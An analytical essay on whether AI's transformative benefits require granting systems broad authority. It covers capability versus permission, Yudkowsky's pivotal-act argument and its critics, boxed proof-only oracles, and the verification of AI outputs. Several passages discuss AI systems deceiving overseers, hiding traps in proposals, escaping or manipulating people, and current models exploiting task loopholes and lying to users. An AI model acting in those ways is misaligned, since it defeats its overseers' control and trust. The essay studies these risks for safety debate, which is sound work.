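# Whether transformative benefits require granting AI systems broad authority

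## What broad authority means and what would count as needing it

Anyone who deploys an AI system has to decide how much it may do on its own. Some writers argue that a system with narrow permissions cannot do the most important work, so transformative benefits require systems that could also do great harm. Others think that bounded systems, which have tight limits on their task, access, time or resources, can deliver most of the value. Transformative benefits here means much faster economic growth, cures for major diseases, or protection from dangerous AI.

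Suppose a research institute asks an AI system to find a cure for a cancer. The institute could let the system read papers and patient data and write suggestions. It could also let the system order materials, run experiments on laboratory robots, spend from a budget and hire people.

Cancer researchers already use AI in the first way. Ghazarian and Gunn (2026) describe three teams that are testing whether AI "lab partners" can turn papers and data into ideas for experiments. AACR's *Eye on AI* (2026) describes a finished case in which Google's Co-Scientist, a system that generates and ranks hypotheses, proposed approved drugs that might also work against acute myeloid leukemia. Thirty experts assessed the proposals, and laboratory tests confirmed that three of the five drugs tested were active against the leukemia. Co-Scientist's role was limited to making the proposals. A drug that is active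 in laboratory tests is still far from being a cure, and most of the remaining work is further experiments and clinical trials.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has the second way in mind. His *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a "virtual biologist" that does nearly everything biologists do, works for days or weeks at a stretch, orders materials and directs experiments. It might control lab robots or just tell people which experiments to run, as a professor tells graduate students. Both arrangements require much the same scientific ability, but if people run the experiments, they can still decline to.

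### Capability and authority

An AI system's capability is what it can do if nothing stops it. Its authority is what its operators permit and equip it to do without asking, including the resources it may use. Companies already set the two at different levels. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme used at the oil company ExxonMobil, which rates each system on a five-step scale, once for capability and once for authority. The capability rating limits how much authority a system can receive. Reviewers then choose the permitted level based on the risk, whether people can undo the system's actions, and who will answer for failures.

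Two of the company's systems run one step below the level of autonomy they are capable of. One finds gaps in drilling-sensor data, works out the cause and launches a repair job. It could do all of this from a single instruction, but a person supervises it and approves consequential actions because a badly run repair can corrupt other systems downstream. The other helps engineers who must review about 20,000 field reports a year. It can plan and carry out analyses, but it only advises on operations because engineers can't reverse a wrong choice of equipment once it is in the well. The two cases show that it is practical to give a system less authority than it is capable of using, but Zheng and colleagues don't estimate how much usefulness either restriction gives up.

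Human organisations routinely separate ability from permission, so a capable employee may still need a signature. But *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) observes that permissions are only part of what restrains an employee. Professional obligations, supervision and the prospect of losing a job or a reputation also restrain people, who often hold back from foolish acts that the rules allow. Software has no straightforward equivalent for several of these restraints, so the same formal permission may carry more risk when an AI system holds it.

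### The dimensions of authority

An AI system's authority varies in at least five respects: the kinds of action it may take, the resources it commands, how long it runs without a check, whether people can reverse what it does, and who approves its actions. Authority can be broad in one respect and narrow in another. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) contrasts two possible agents (systems that choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal). One has access only to a calculator but runs in the background all day without supervision. The other has many tools but stops to ask its user before using them.

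**Kinds of action and resources.** An AI agent named Luna was given a wide range of actions in running a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in real businesses, signed a three-year lease and put Luna in charge. According to blooloop, a news site for the attractions industry, Luna had a corporate credit card, a phone number, email, internet access and a view through the security cameras, and it chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor. It also advertised jobs, held phone interviews and took on two full-time workers, though Fortune (2026) notes that Andon Labs is their formal employer. Its mistakes were small in scale. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan while working through a website's country menu.

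In an earlier shopkeeping experiment, Anthropic let an agent make a similar range of business decisions but gave it much less ability to affect the outside world. Its email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs staff acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

**Duration.** The A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes and tests new materials, is nearly the reverse of the shop, because it runs for a long time but within a very small set of actions. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes how robots mix, bake and scan powders through the night with nobody present, and how each result feeds the next experiment. If a rack jams, the work halts and a graduate student gets an alert. People set the direction of the research.

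OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports a similar arrangement in biology. The model designed more than 36,000 reactions over six rounds, and Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory ran them. The cost of making one test protein fell 40% below the best earlier result. A program checked every design before it ran, but only for whether the robots could physically carry it out, and people still handled the reagents and improved the protocols. The system had real authority to experiment, and it produced a useful result without authority to buy, hire or choose a different problem.

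Long running times add a danger because errors build on one another. Mukherjee (2026), in *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, describes a drug-research agent that made a small error and kept going, and asks what happens when a wrong answer becomes the basis for the next decision.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists reversibility among eleven characteristics of a delegated task. An agent's work can be undone if it only drafts an email or flags a database entry, but not if it sends the email or deletes the database. Zheng and colleagues contrast an agent that commits changes to a code repository, where people can restore the old version, with one that sends control commands to a chemical plant. Irreversible acts can be trivial, as sending an email often is, so we also have to judge how bad the act could be.

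Feng and colleagues grade an AI system's autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. People can also approve rules instead of single actions. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions already delegate this way and proposes the same for AI. The system would act freely within the approved range, ask at its edge, and pass the matter on or abstain beyond it. However, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) argues that higher autonomy is only possible with less frequent or weaker outside direction.

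Authority has several dimensions, so two arrangements cannot always be ranked by how much of it they grant. Shajari defines an ordering in which arrangement A is no wider than arrangement B if A is no more permissive than B on any dimension. Under this ordering, cutting a trading agent's position limits during a market disruption narrows its authority if nothing else changes. If a laboratory system is allowed to run for a week instead of a night but loses its right to buy reagents, the old and new arrangements are incomparable, because the new one is more permissive on one dimension and less permissive on another. The term "broad authority" is therefore best reserved for arrangements that allow many kinds of action, over a long time, including actions that are hard to reverse.

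An early classification packed several of these dimensions into single labels. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), divided advanced AI systems into four types:

- An oracle answers questions.
- A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one.
- A sovereign acts in the world on an open-ended mandate, in pursuit of broad and possibly very long-range aims.
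- A tool resembles ordinary software, in that its designers did not build it to pursue goals.

The labels are still useful, but current systems fit more than one. The A-Lab works through the night without new commands, as a sovereign would, but its goals are barely broader than a tool's. Bostrom also considered a genie that shows its user a preview of the outcome before acting. The preview changes who approves the action, but the system is still a genie.

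### Three kinds of benefit

There is no reason to expect economic growth, scientific and medical advances, and protection from other people's dangerous AI to all need the same authority, though people debating AI's benefits often don't distinguish between them.

Economic growth comes from a vast number of ordinary tasks, most of which have small stakes individually. An economy could in principle automate much of its work using systems that each have narrow permissions. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) generalizes this idea, describing AI as many services that perform bounded tasks and together do whatever people want done, including developing new services. Systems with narrow permissions can still pose a large combined risk if they share a flaw and fail together.

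How much access an AI system needs to do science varies by field. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, compares mathematics, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no resources, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A system that proves theorems needs almost no access to the outside world, while one that studies tumours depends on somebody doing experiments. Zitnik's proposal still leaves scientists to choose which experiments to do.

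Amodei's forecast for biology offers support both for and against the need for broad authority. Amodei thinks that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the field's progress, and that more talented researchers could make them ten or more times as fast. As evidence, Amodei says that the same few people often make such discoveries repeatedly, and that many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. That is an argument for more capability, and much of the gain might come as ideas that people then test. But Amodei also insists that AI must speed up the whole research process, including experiments. Some of the limits Amodei lists would remain even with wider permissions, such as the time cells take to grow and the legal requirements on clinical trials.

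Protection from dangerous AI differs in kind from medicine because it depends on what other people do. A new leukemia drug keeps its value whatever a rival laboratory builds, but limiting one AI does not by itself stop someone else from building an unlimited one. Some writers therefore think protection requires a pivotal act, a single large action that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. If they are right, the case for broad authority could be strong for protection and weak for medicine.

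### A measure of the exchange

The rival positions become easier to compare with a little notation. Take one kind of benefit and a given state of technology. For every possible arrangement *a* of tasks, permissions and checks, let B(*a*) be the benefit it yields and H(*a*) the worst harm that could follow, whether from the system's own aims, from error or from misuse. Then

V(h) = the largest B(*a*) among all arrangements with H(*a*) ≤ h.

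V(h) is the greatest benefit obtainable when the worst harm is capped at h. It never falls as h rises, because every arrangement that meets a tight cap also meets a looser one, so the dispute is about the shape of the curve.

In a marginal trade-off, a tight cap still allows most of the benefit, so loosening it adds little. The numbers in both tables below are invented. Harm is in arbitrary units, and benefit is a percentage of the most any arrangement could yield.

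| Cap on worst harm, h | Marginal trade-off: V(h) |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 70 |
| 10 | 85 |
| 100 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 100 |

In a sharp trade-off, little is available until the permitted harm is very large, and then much arrives at once.

| Cap on worst harm, h | Sharp trade-off: V(h) |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 |
| 100 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 100 |

A society that refuses any risk above 100 gives up 5 points of benefit in the first table and 95 in the second. Real curves may well have several steps, and they will change over time. Better checking methods raise V(h) at a given cap, while a more capable system may do more harm with the same permissions.

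Because V(h) refers to the best arrangement under the cap, the failure of one clumsy restriction does not show that the curve is low. Showing that an unrestricted system achieves more does not help answer the question either, because that is true in both tables. The leukemia study shows that V(h) for medicine is above zero at a low cap, but it gives little evidence of how high it goes.

The harm an AI system could do is also separate from how much authority it has. An oracle has very narrow authority, but its answer to a question about weapons could still do enormous damage if someone misused it. A benefit *needs* broad authority if no narrower arrangement can deliver it. The trade-off is sharp if every arrangement that delivers most of the benefit could also do very great harm. Someone who argues that the trade-off is sharp because the benefit needs broad authority has to show both that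 narrow arrangements fail and that broad ones cannot be made safe.

### Needing authority and being given it

People often also claim that AI systems will be given broad authority whether or not the benefits require it. That is a separate claim, and V(h) does not test it. V(h) describes what is obtainable under a cap, but firms may exceed the cap. Given the figures in the marginal table, a company might accept ten times the risk for the last 5 points, particularly if the harm would fall on others.

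*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI agents, warns that organisations under productivity pressure "ratchet delegation upward", and recommends making it routine to take authority back. Drexler argues that competition gives little incentive to hand AI systems strategic decisions, as opposed to tasks. There is some support for both views. Andon Labs gave an agent a shop and a credit card as an experiment, while Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay at the three lowest of their five levels of permission, where people either do the work themselves or supervise it. If the pressure to delegate proves strong, rules and liability are the remedy, provided that limiting AI systems' authority sacrifices little of the benefit. If the trade-off is sharp, those rules would forfeit most of it.

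## The argument that no weak system can perform a pivotal act

The best-known argument for a sharp trade-off concerns protection from other people's AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, made it in 2022 in "AGI Ruin", a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across all kinds of intellectual work. Yudkowsky thinks developers don't know how to align such a system, which at a minimum means giving it goals compatible with human survival. His argument has five premises:

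1. Rivals catch up. Once one developer has an AI that could destroy the world, several others will have one within months or a few years.
2. A safe but weak AI does not stop them.
3. Stopping them takes great power, more than people can muster without AI.
4. No AI with that much power is passively safe, meaning safe because it is too weak to do great harm whatever it aims at.
5. Developers cannot practise the decisive act in safe conditions, so they cannot get it right by trial and error.

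If all five are true, someone has to use an AI that could kill everyone, and must first align it well enough that it doesn't. In Yudkowsky's phrase, there are no "pivotal weak acts".

Yudkowsky has called the problem with weak systems the "safe-but-useless" trade-off. He points out that a sponge is passively safe, but making one does nothing about a competitor who is six months behind.

If people could stop the rivals by themselves, they could do it today without waiting for AI. Yudkowsky thinks they can't, because the rivals don't want to stop and are about as capable as anyone trying to stop them. The AI must therefore be powerful enough to do something that people could not have worked out for themselves.

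The claim about passive safety rests on how skills generalize. In an online conversation in 2021, Yudkowsky told the AI researcher Richard Ngo that nobody can build a system that is very good at driving red cars but unable to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common. By the same reasoning, an AI that can defeat every rival project has skills that would also help it attack people in general. "AGI Ruin" compares such a system to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while somebody actively maintains the features that prevent a meltdown.

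An AI can learn a board game from millions of low-stakes attempts, but it can't practice shutting down the world's AI projects this way because the other developers would notice its failures. What it learned on safe tasks has to carry over to a very different one.

In the earlier notation, Yudkowsky's claim is that V(h) for protection stays close to zero until the cap on harm is high enough to include human extinction.

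### Burning all GPUs

Yudkowsky's standard example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs". Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the chips used to train and run most advanced AI. In the version he described to Ngo, an AI builds self-replicating, molecular-scale machines that spread through the open air, melt every GPU and do nothing else.

He does not advocate this. He says it slightly overstates the power a pivotal act requires and would be a poor choice in practice, because the machines would have to find chips in a complicated open world and the designers would have to get many details right. He told Ngo that he had an easier act in mind but did not name it because, like every pivotal act he knows of, it lies outside the Overton window, the range of proposals people consider politically acceptable.

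Yudkowsky uses the example to test ideas about alignment. He asks how a developer would use a given idea to align an AI that could shut down all the world's GPUs. He thinks many clever proposals fail this test, either because they only work on systems too weak for the job or because a system strong enough to do it would no longer be easy to align.

However, the argument needs a lower limit on the power required, a reason to think that no much weaker act would work, and an overestimate gives only an upper limit. For the lower limit, Yudkowsky offers the dilemma about human power and the fact that people have looked for a weak pivotal act and found none. That failed search is weaker evidence than it seems, because he keeps his own candidate act private and others may be doing the same.

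### Where authority enters

Most of the argument is about capability. The premises about power and passive safety describe what an AI can do, and the premise about rivals describes the rest of the world. Authority comes up in the example of a GPU-burning system, which Yudkowsky notes somebody would have at least purportedly authorized to build nanotechnology. The system's authority would be broad, since it would also have permission to destroy property in every country, irreversibly and without asking anyone along the way.

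"AGI Ruin", though, treats a system authorized to build such machines as no more dangerous than an unauthorized one that is clever enough to get onto the internet and pay somebody to mix the ingredients. On this view, the danger does not depend on permission, because a sufficiently capable AI can do what its developers have not authorized.

The argument therefore supports a claim about capability more directly than one about authority. An AI might have only the narrow authority to design the machines, leaving people to build and release them, but Yudkowsky would still consider it about as dangerous. When Ngo suggested that solving intellectual problems might be safer than acting in the world, Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI has effects in the world, whatever its developers call it. If people couldn't check such a design before building it, the trade-off between benefit and risk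 would be sharp even though the AI needed little formal authority.

### One decisive act or many contributions

The claim that rivals catch up quickly has some support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but let others continue, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. These estimates roughly match the range of three months to two years that Yudkowsky gave Ngo, but they are not independent of his, because Scher and colleagues also work at MIRI. They also describe catching up with today's best systems, and nobody knows how far those are from one that could destroy the world.

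In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) accepts much of Yudkowsky's pessimism but calls the idea of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided. He thinks aligned AI systems can shorten the dangerous period in several ordinary ways, none of which has to be decisive alone. They can advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is a threat, and use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI would need to grow explosively. Free energy here means easy gains that nobody has yet taken, such as profitable work that no one is doing.

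Christiano also objects to the politics of a pivotal act. A laboratory with enough hard power to confiscate or destroy the world's computers would have enough to dictate a new world order. States would correctly see it as a threat to their existence, and Christiano expects them to respond more strongly and effectively than Yudkowsky expects. Anyone who prefers this route to ordinary policy work has to be extremely confident that policy will fail. Christiano thinks an international restriction on powerful computers would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gives it better odds than Yudkowsky gives humanity's survival overall.

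This is a good reply to the claim that a single act is needed, but it does less to answer the claim about power, because the contributions still have to add up to enough. Alignment research protects people only if the least careful developer uses it, and a demonstration works only if somebody acts on it. Christiano is not confident that people will do these things. He says he already thought the odds of humanity rising to such challenges were only about even, and the world's experience with COVID lowered his estimate.

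In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch (2022) argues for bringing about the large change through a "pivotal process", in which many states and companies each carry out a part. Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that nothing weak enough to be passively safe could bring about the change on its own, and takes this as a reason why no single institution should try.

Critch gives the example of an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices around the world emits electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. A single institution that imposed this system on everyone would be performing a pivotal act. Separate governments and companies could achieve the same result piecemeal by designing and building the devices and installing them in their own territories. A laboratory that openly intends to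 burn everyone's GPUs frightens its competitors into racing to act first. It also has to hire people willing to violate property laws and national borders, whom its own managers might reasonably fear.

Yudkowsky answered that the proposal sounds less frightening than his only because it is vaguer. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Other commenters argued that a system that detects rogue AI would have to process huge amounts of information in complicated ways, so a superhuman hacker could probably break into it. They added that a false alarm could trigger something close to a missile strike, possibly on another country's territory.

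Dividing the work among institutions gives each of them less authority, which reduces the risk of one laboratory or one AI seizing control. But the finished network would be just as powerful, and an intruder who took over the pulse emitters could shut down much of the world's infrastructure.

### Gradual progress and the order of thresholds

Other critics say that Yudkowsky treats AI systems as either weak and harmless or strong and deadly, and ignores those in between. Jan Kulveit (2022), in *Continuity Assumptions*, argues that if AI improves continuously, even if steeply, intermediate systems will exist. One might be slightly superhuman in some field and quite general, yet still bad at planning to kill everyone. Another might have deceptive tendencies but be clumsy at deception. Developers who kept testing a model for deception during training would catch it at the clumsy stage, because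 a model doesn't go from hopeless at deception to undetectable in one training step. They would then have more than one try at alignment, and they might use each aligned system to help align the next. Kulveit counts the premises about weak systems, pivotal acts and practice among those that depend heavily on an assumed jump in capability.

The strongest reply to Kulveit is that gradual progress is not enough by itself. A commenter on Kulveit's post explains this with two thresholds. X is the point at which an AI could kill everyone if its developers had not aligned it, and Y is the point at which people could use an AI to perform a pivotal act. A passively safe pivotal act is possible only if Y comes before X.

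Suppose, with invented numbers, that capability rises smoothly by one point a month. If X is at 50 and Y is at 60, developers see the danger coming, but then spend ten months with systems that could kill everyone and still can't stop a rival. With the same smooth progress, if X is at 60 and Y is at 50, they have ten months in which to act safely.

The speed of progress matters as well. Another commenter on Kulveit's post imagined an algorithm that goes from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours. That progress would be mathematically continuous but too fast to help anyone. Kulveit replied that developers could still choose to stop partway, especially if they had already learned from a smaller disaster to watch for danger. The first commenter expected that even two years would be wasted, because competition would rule out a pause.

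The order of X and Y depends partly on whether the two sets of skills can be built separately. A pivotal act might need brilliant science and engineering, while killing everyone might also need strategy, deception and a goal that calls for it. Ngo thought an AI could have the scientific skills without the rest. He argued that evolution did little to optimize human brains for science, so it should be easier to build an AI with Einstein's talent for science than one with the same talent for taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed but thought people overestimate how separate the skills are because they don't know what the skills have in common. He cited GPT-3, a 2020 language model that had generalized across subjects more than many expected. Ngo saw GPT-3 as a system that could reason about many things without pursuing goals of its own. Both readings fit GPT-3, so the example did little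 to settle the disagreement.

Kulveit disputes that the two thresholds are fixed. No single AI can kill everyone today, and Kulveit would try to keep it that way by strengthening the world's defences as AI improves, so that the capability needed to kill everyone keeps rising. Christiano similarly expects that by the time any AI can build deadly nanotechnology, slightly weaker ones will already have transformed research, so the world will be better defended than it is today.

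The commenter who proposed X and Y doubted that defences would keep up. People would need to defend against engineered plagues, attacks on the power grid, tricks that start a nuclear war and many other threats, some of them harder to block than to launch. The defenders would also have to obey laws and would not fully trust their own AI. To protect nuclear weapons from a hostile AI, for example, a military might have to give a friendly one complete access to the computers that control the weapons, and the commenter didn't expect any military to agree. Defence by many bounded systems avoids a pivotal act, but it may still require giving some of those systems authority that nobody should want to grant.

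Even if Y does come first, developers who aim for the safe stretch between Y and X would still have to recognize X before reaching it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, reject a wait-and-see approach in the online resources for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because nobody knows where the critical thresholds are.

### Three candidate weak acts

Developers might put a slightly superhuman AI on an isolated computer and ask it only for alignment research. They could reset it after each answer and compare the answers of separate copies. Ngo proposed something similar, an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than people can.

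Yudkowsky thought using an AI to solve alignment would be more dangerous than using one to engineer nanotechnology. To solve alignment, an AI has to think in detail about how to write AI code and about human psychology, and both subjects are close to the skills it would need to escape or manipulate people. He was much more open to an AI that only proves mathematical theorems. He told Ngo that if proving one hard theorem would immediately save the world, there would be a plausible though uncertain way to do it with a system that never thinks very deeply. He did not know of any such theorem, and better theorem provers do not remove that obstacle.

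Yudkowsky and Soares later made the same case in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*. They think an AI that could understand intelligence well enough to build it deliberately would be smart enough to deceive, because the best human scientists have made only a little progress on that problem in seventy years. They add that people could not tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones.

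*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, relies on quantity instead. It imagines 10,000 emulations of the most competent and trustworthy researchers, each running at ten times human speed. Together they would do 100,000 years of research every calendar year, though none would be cleverer than the person it copies. The disagreement is then about whether alignment mostly takes a great deal of competent work, which such a workforce could do, or an insight beyond any human, which more copies would not provide. Very little is known about which is true, because few people have worked on the problem for long. The proposal also depends on the copies being as trustworthy as the originals, and ensuring that is itself a small alignment problem.

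An AI that behaves badly in a controlled test might convince governments or rival developers to stop development, and it would need no authority outside the laboratory to do so. In "AGI Ruin", Yudkowsky mocked the related idea of deploying GPT-4 on Twitter to improve public debate. He said this might be "cool" but that a rival laboratory would destroy the world six months later anyway. He objects that persuasion leaves the least convinced developer free to carry on. That is correct if the audience is a group of competing companies, but much less clear if it is a government that can order all the companies under it to stop.

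States that sign a treaty limiting AI will want proof that the others are complying. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would rely on tracking chip supply chains, monitoring electricity use, inspecting sites and protecting whistleblowers. An AI of modest ability could plausibly help sort the data. It would not need to act on its findings, so its authority could be very narrow.

By Yudkowsky's standard, this fails because it can't produce the treaty. Scher and colleagues say their agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if states adopted it today, but that the political will does not exist. AI could make inspections cheaper or more reliable, which might make states that distrust each other more willing to sign, but no one has shown how large that effect would be.

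The dilemma about human power applies to both demonstrations and treaty verification. People can already warn governments and inspect data centres, so neither counts as an act that requires AI under Yudkowsky's definition. However, an act that is possible today may still be unlikely. A weak AI that made an effective treaty much more likely would not be performing a pivotal act by itself, but the dilemma gives no reason to think its contribution would be small.

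### The call for an international halt

MIRI's strategy has moved in this direction. According to MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the institute began to shift from technical research towards policy and communication in mid-2023. Yudkowsky and Soares now argue in *Resources for Chapter 13* of their book that the only real path forward is a long worldwide ban on advanced AI development.

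The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues shows what a ban might involve. The United States and China would lead it. States would forbid training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations). DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times that limit. States would also require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. States would restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, but people could keep using existing AI.

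Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a milder plan from July 2026, in which Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and others propose an international deal to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

A worldwide ban that states actually enforced would be a pivotal act that people could perform themselves, so an AI would not have to supply the power. In 2021 Yudkowsky told Ngo that there was apparently no such act. "AGI Ruin" had left room for a ban, because it says that restraint by the leading developers only delays the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stops worldwide. The draft agreement is meant to stop both. One can still believe that no weak AI can stop rival developers but that governments can.

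If governments can enforce a halt on dangerous AI development, protection from dangerous AI does not require giving any AI broad authority, but governments would need a good deal of authority themselves. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, intelligence agencies would search for hidden chips, and coalition members could impose sanctions and disrupt forbidden projects. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this creates some openings for authoritarian rule, though they judge that the present course creates more. They also accept that a halt would forgo beneficial capabilities. Because the halt limits capability and not just authority, even users who had never planned to give an AI much freedom would lose some of those benefits.

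Yudkowsky and Soares say that monitoring cannot last forever, so the ban would also have to end at some point. Better algorithms would steadily increase what a developer could do with a legal amount of computing power, which is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. In *Why would making humans smarter help?* they suggest using the time to enhance human intelligence so that people could solve alignment over years or decades, and add that carefully targeted AI for biotechnology might speed this up. A bounded system would then have a supporting role in protection, but only after a halt had removed the rivals who made weak systems useless in the original argument.

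### Useful systems in 2025 and 2026

AI has clearly become useful in science and engineering before becoming able to kill everyone. Examples include Co-Scientist's leukemia proposals and GPT-5's protein experiments. Scher and colleagues note that some major technology companies say AI writes a substantial fraction of their code, but they don't suggest that these systems could overpower humanity. Christiano predicted in 2022 that AI would meaningfully help research, by suggesting ideas and finding problems with them, well before it became catastrophically dangerous. Events so far fit that prediction.

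Valuable work by weak systems also fits Yudkowsky's argument. He argued only that such systems could not stop rivals, and no AI has yet done so. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists what happens before the first superhuman AI as one of three questions they leave open.

The evidence on alignment is more contested. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because there seemed to be no point in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut an estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. Transformer argues that some of the biggest problems remain far from solved. Scher and colleagues point out that recent models still exploit loopholes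 in their tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' efforts. Good behaviour from current systems is encouraging, but Yudkowsky's worry is about systems past X, which nobody can test safely.

What the useful systems speed up also matters. Christiano expects that AI able to double the pace of AI research would also greatly speed up alignment research, and he acknowledges that both timetables would shorten. Suppose that at today's pace alignment would take 20 more years and X is 10 years away. If AI makes both kinds of research ten times as fast, alignment takes two years and X arrives in one. In this example, AI would have to speed up alignment more than twice as much as everything else for alignment to come first.

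## Using results that people or machines can check

An AI system needs very little authority if its only job is to produce results, such as proofs, programs or designs, that a person or another piece of software can check. People use only the results that pass, so nobody has to trust the system or let it act on its own results. The value of this arrangement depends on which important results can be checked and on how hard it is to get a bad one past the checker.

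### A box that outputs only proofs

Yudkowsky describes an extreme version in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia he helped to found. In it, Alice thinks an AI that only answers questions would be safe, and Bob doubts it. Alice proposes sealing the AI in a chamber on the Moon with a single radio link. Bob replies that it could manipulate the people who read its answers. Alice then limits each answer to a few bits and proposes asking which of two policies is better for the world. Bob says they could not trust the AI's choice.

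Alice finally allows the AI to output only proofs of theorems that people have picked in advance. Each proof must use the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, a standard foundation for mathematics. A verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, so people learn one bit per theorem. Thermite then destroys the verifier. A hostile AI could hold back a proof it had found, but it could not make anyone believe a false theorem, and nobody would read what it wrote.

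Bob accepts that this might work but calls it useless. Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and Bob asks how the answer would save the world. He thinks the box could have advanced some areas of mathematics by decades but MIRI's own research by a month at most, because most of that research is working out which theorems to prove. When Alice offers to let the AI suggest theorems as well, Bob worries that it would propose a framework for future AI with a trap hidden inside, even though the theorem that came with it could be true.

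### Whether people could check a decisive output

"AGI Ruin" extends Bob's objection to everything an AI might hand over. In items 28 to 30 of its list, Yudkowsky argues that an AI smarter than people in some field considers options they would never think of, so they can't check its work by going through the same options. He adds that its outputs take effect in a world nobody fully understands, so reading a plan does not reveal whether the consequences will be good. Finally, in his view, a pivotal act that people can't already perform must rely on something the AI knows and they don't. If they could trace all the plan's effects in advance, the AI would have to be weaker than they are in that field. He concludes that there is no pivotal output that people could check and then safely use.

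He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who would not understand why the air comes out cold. But that person could still build the machine and feel the air. People often check things this way, without understanding why they work. The comparison is much stronger for a plan that people can carry out only once and cannot undo.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano calls Yudkowsky's claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He says that checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field of practical research and development. He also expects the first transformative AI systems to learn small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in large collaborative projects. Reviewers would then have many pieces to inspect instead of one enormous plan. Christiano says his main hopes for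 alignment do not depend on this.

*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, by the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022), disputes the general rule that checking a solution is easier than producing one. Wentworth traces the intuition to NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Checking is easier than solving within that class, but only because the definition leaves out other problems. His counterexample is writing a program that halts, or eventually stops running. Such a program is easy to write, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts.

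A user can get around the counterexample by refusing any program that lacks a proof that it halts. Checking then becomes easy, but the user also rejects some good programs. In many fields, people can likewise make a checker more reliable by making it stricter, but they lose the good results it now rejects.

Wentworth also used the example of air conditioners, specifically portable ones with a single hose. These blow air out of the window, which draws warm air into the house through gaps elsewhere. Buyers feel the cold air in front of the machine and rate it highly. Christiano thought this effect reduced cooling less than Wentworth supposed. If Wentworth is right, millions of customers can miss a fault even in an ordinary product, when nobody has tried to hide it.

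### The proofs of 2026

In 2026 AI systems did much of what Alice had hoped for. They wrote mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language precise enough for a computer to check every step.

Human experts still did some of the checking. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes a partial result from August on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros fit the hypothesis, and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, raised that proven minimum to 67.2%. Two of the company's mathematicians validated the paper, two outside experts examined it, and Claude also wrote a formal proof.

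In September Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem on paper in 1995, and mathematicians had needed months to verify his 129 pages. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, working largely autonomously.

Proofs of famous open problems came next. On October 6, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are extremely hard to solve even approximately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the proof came with a Lean certificate, as did some but not all of the 372 results released with it. Later that month, OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, in *Working with academic communities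 to build scientific understanding*. Its models found the proof on October 18 and put it into Lean the next day.

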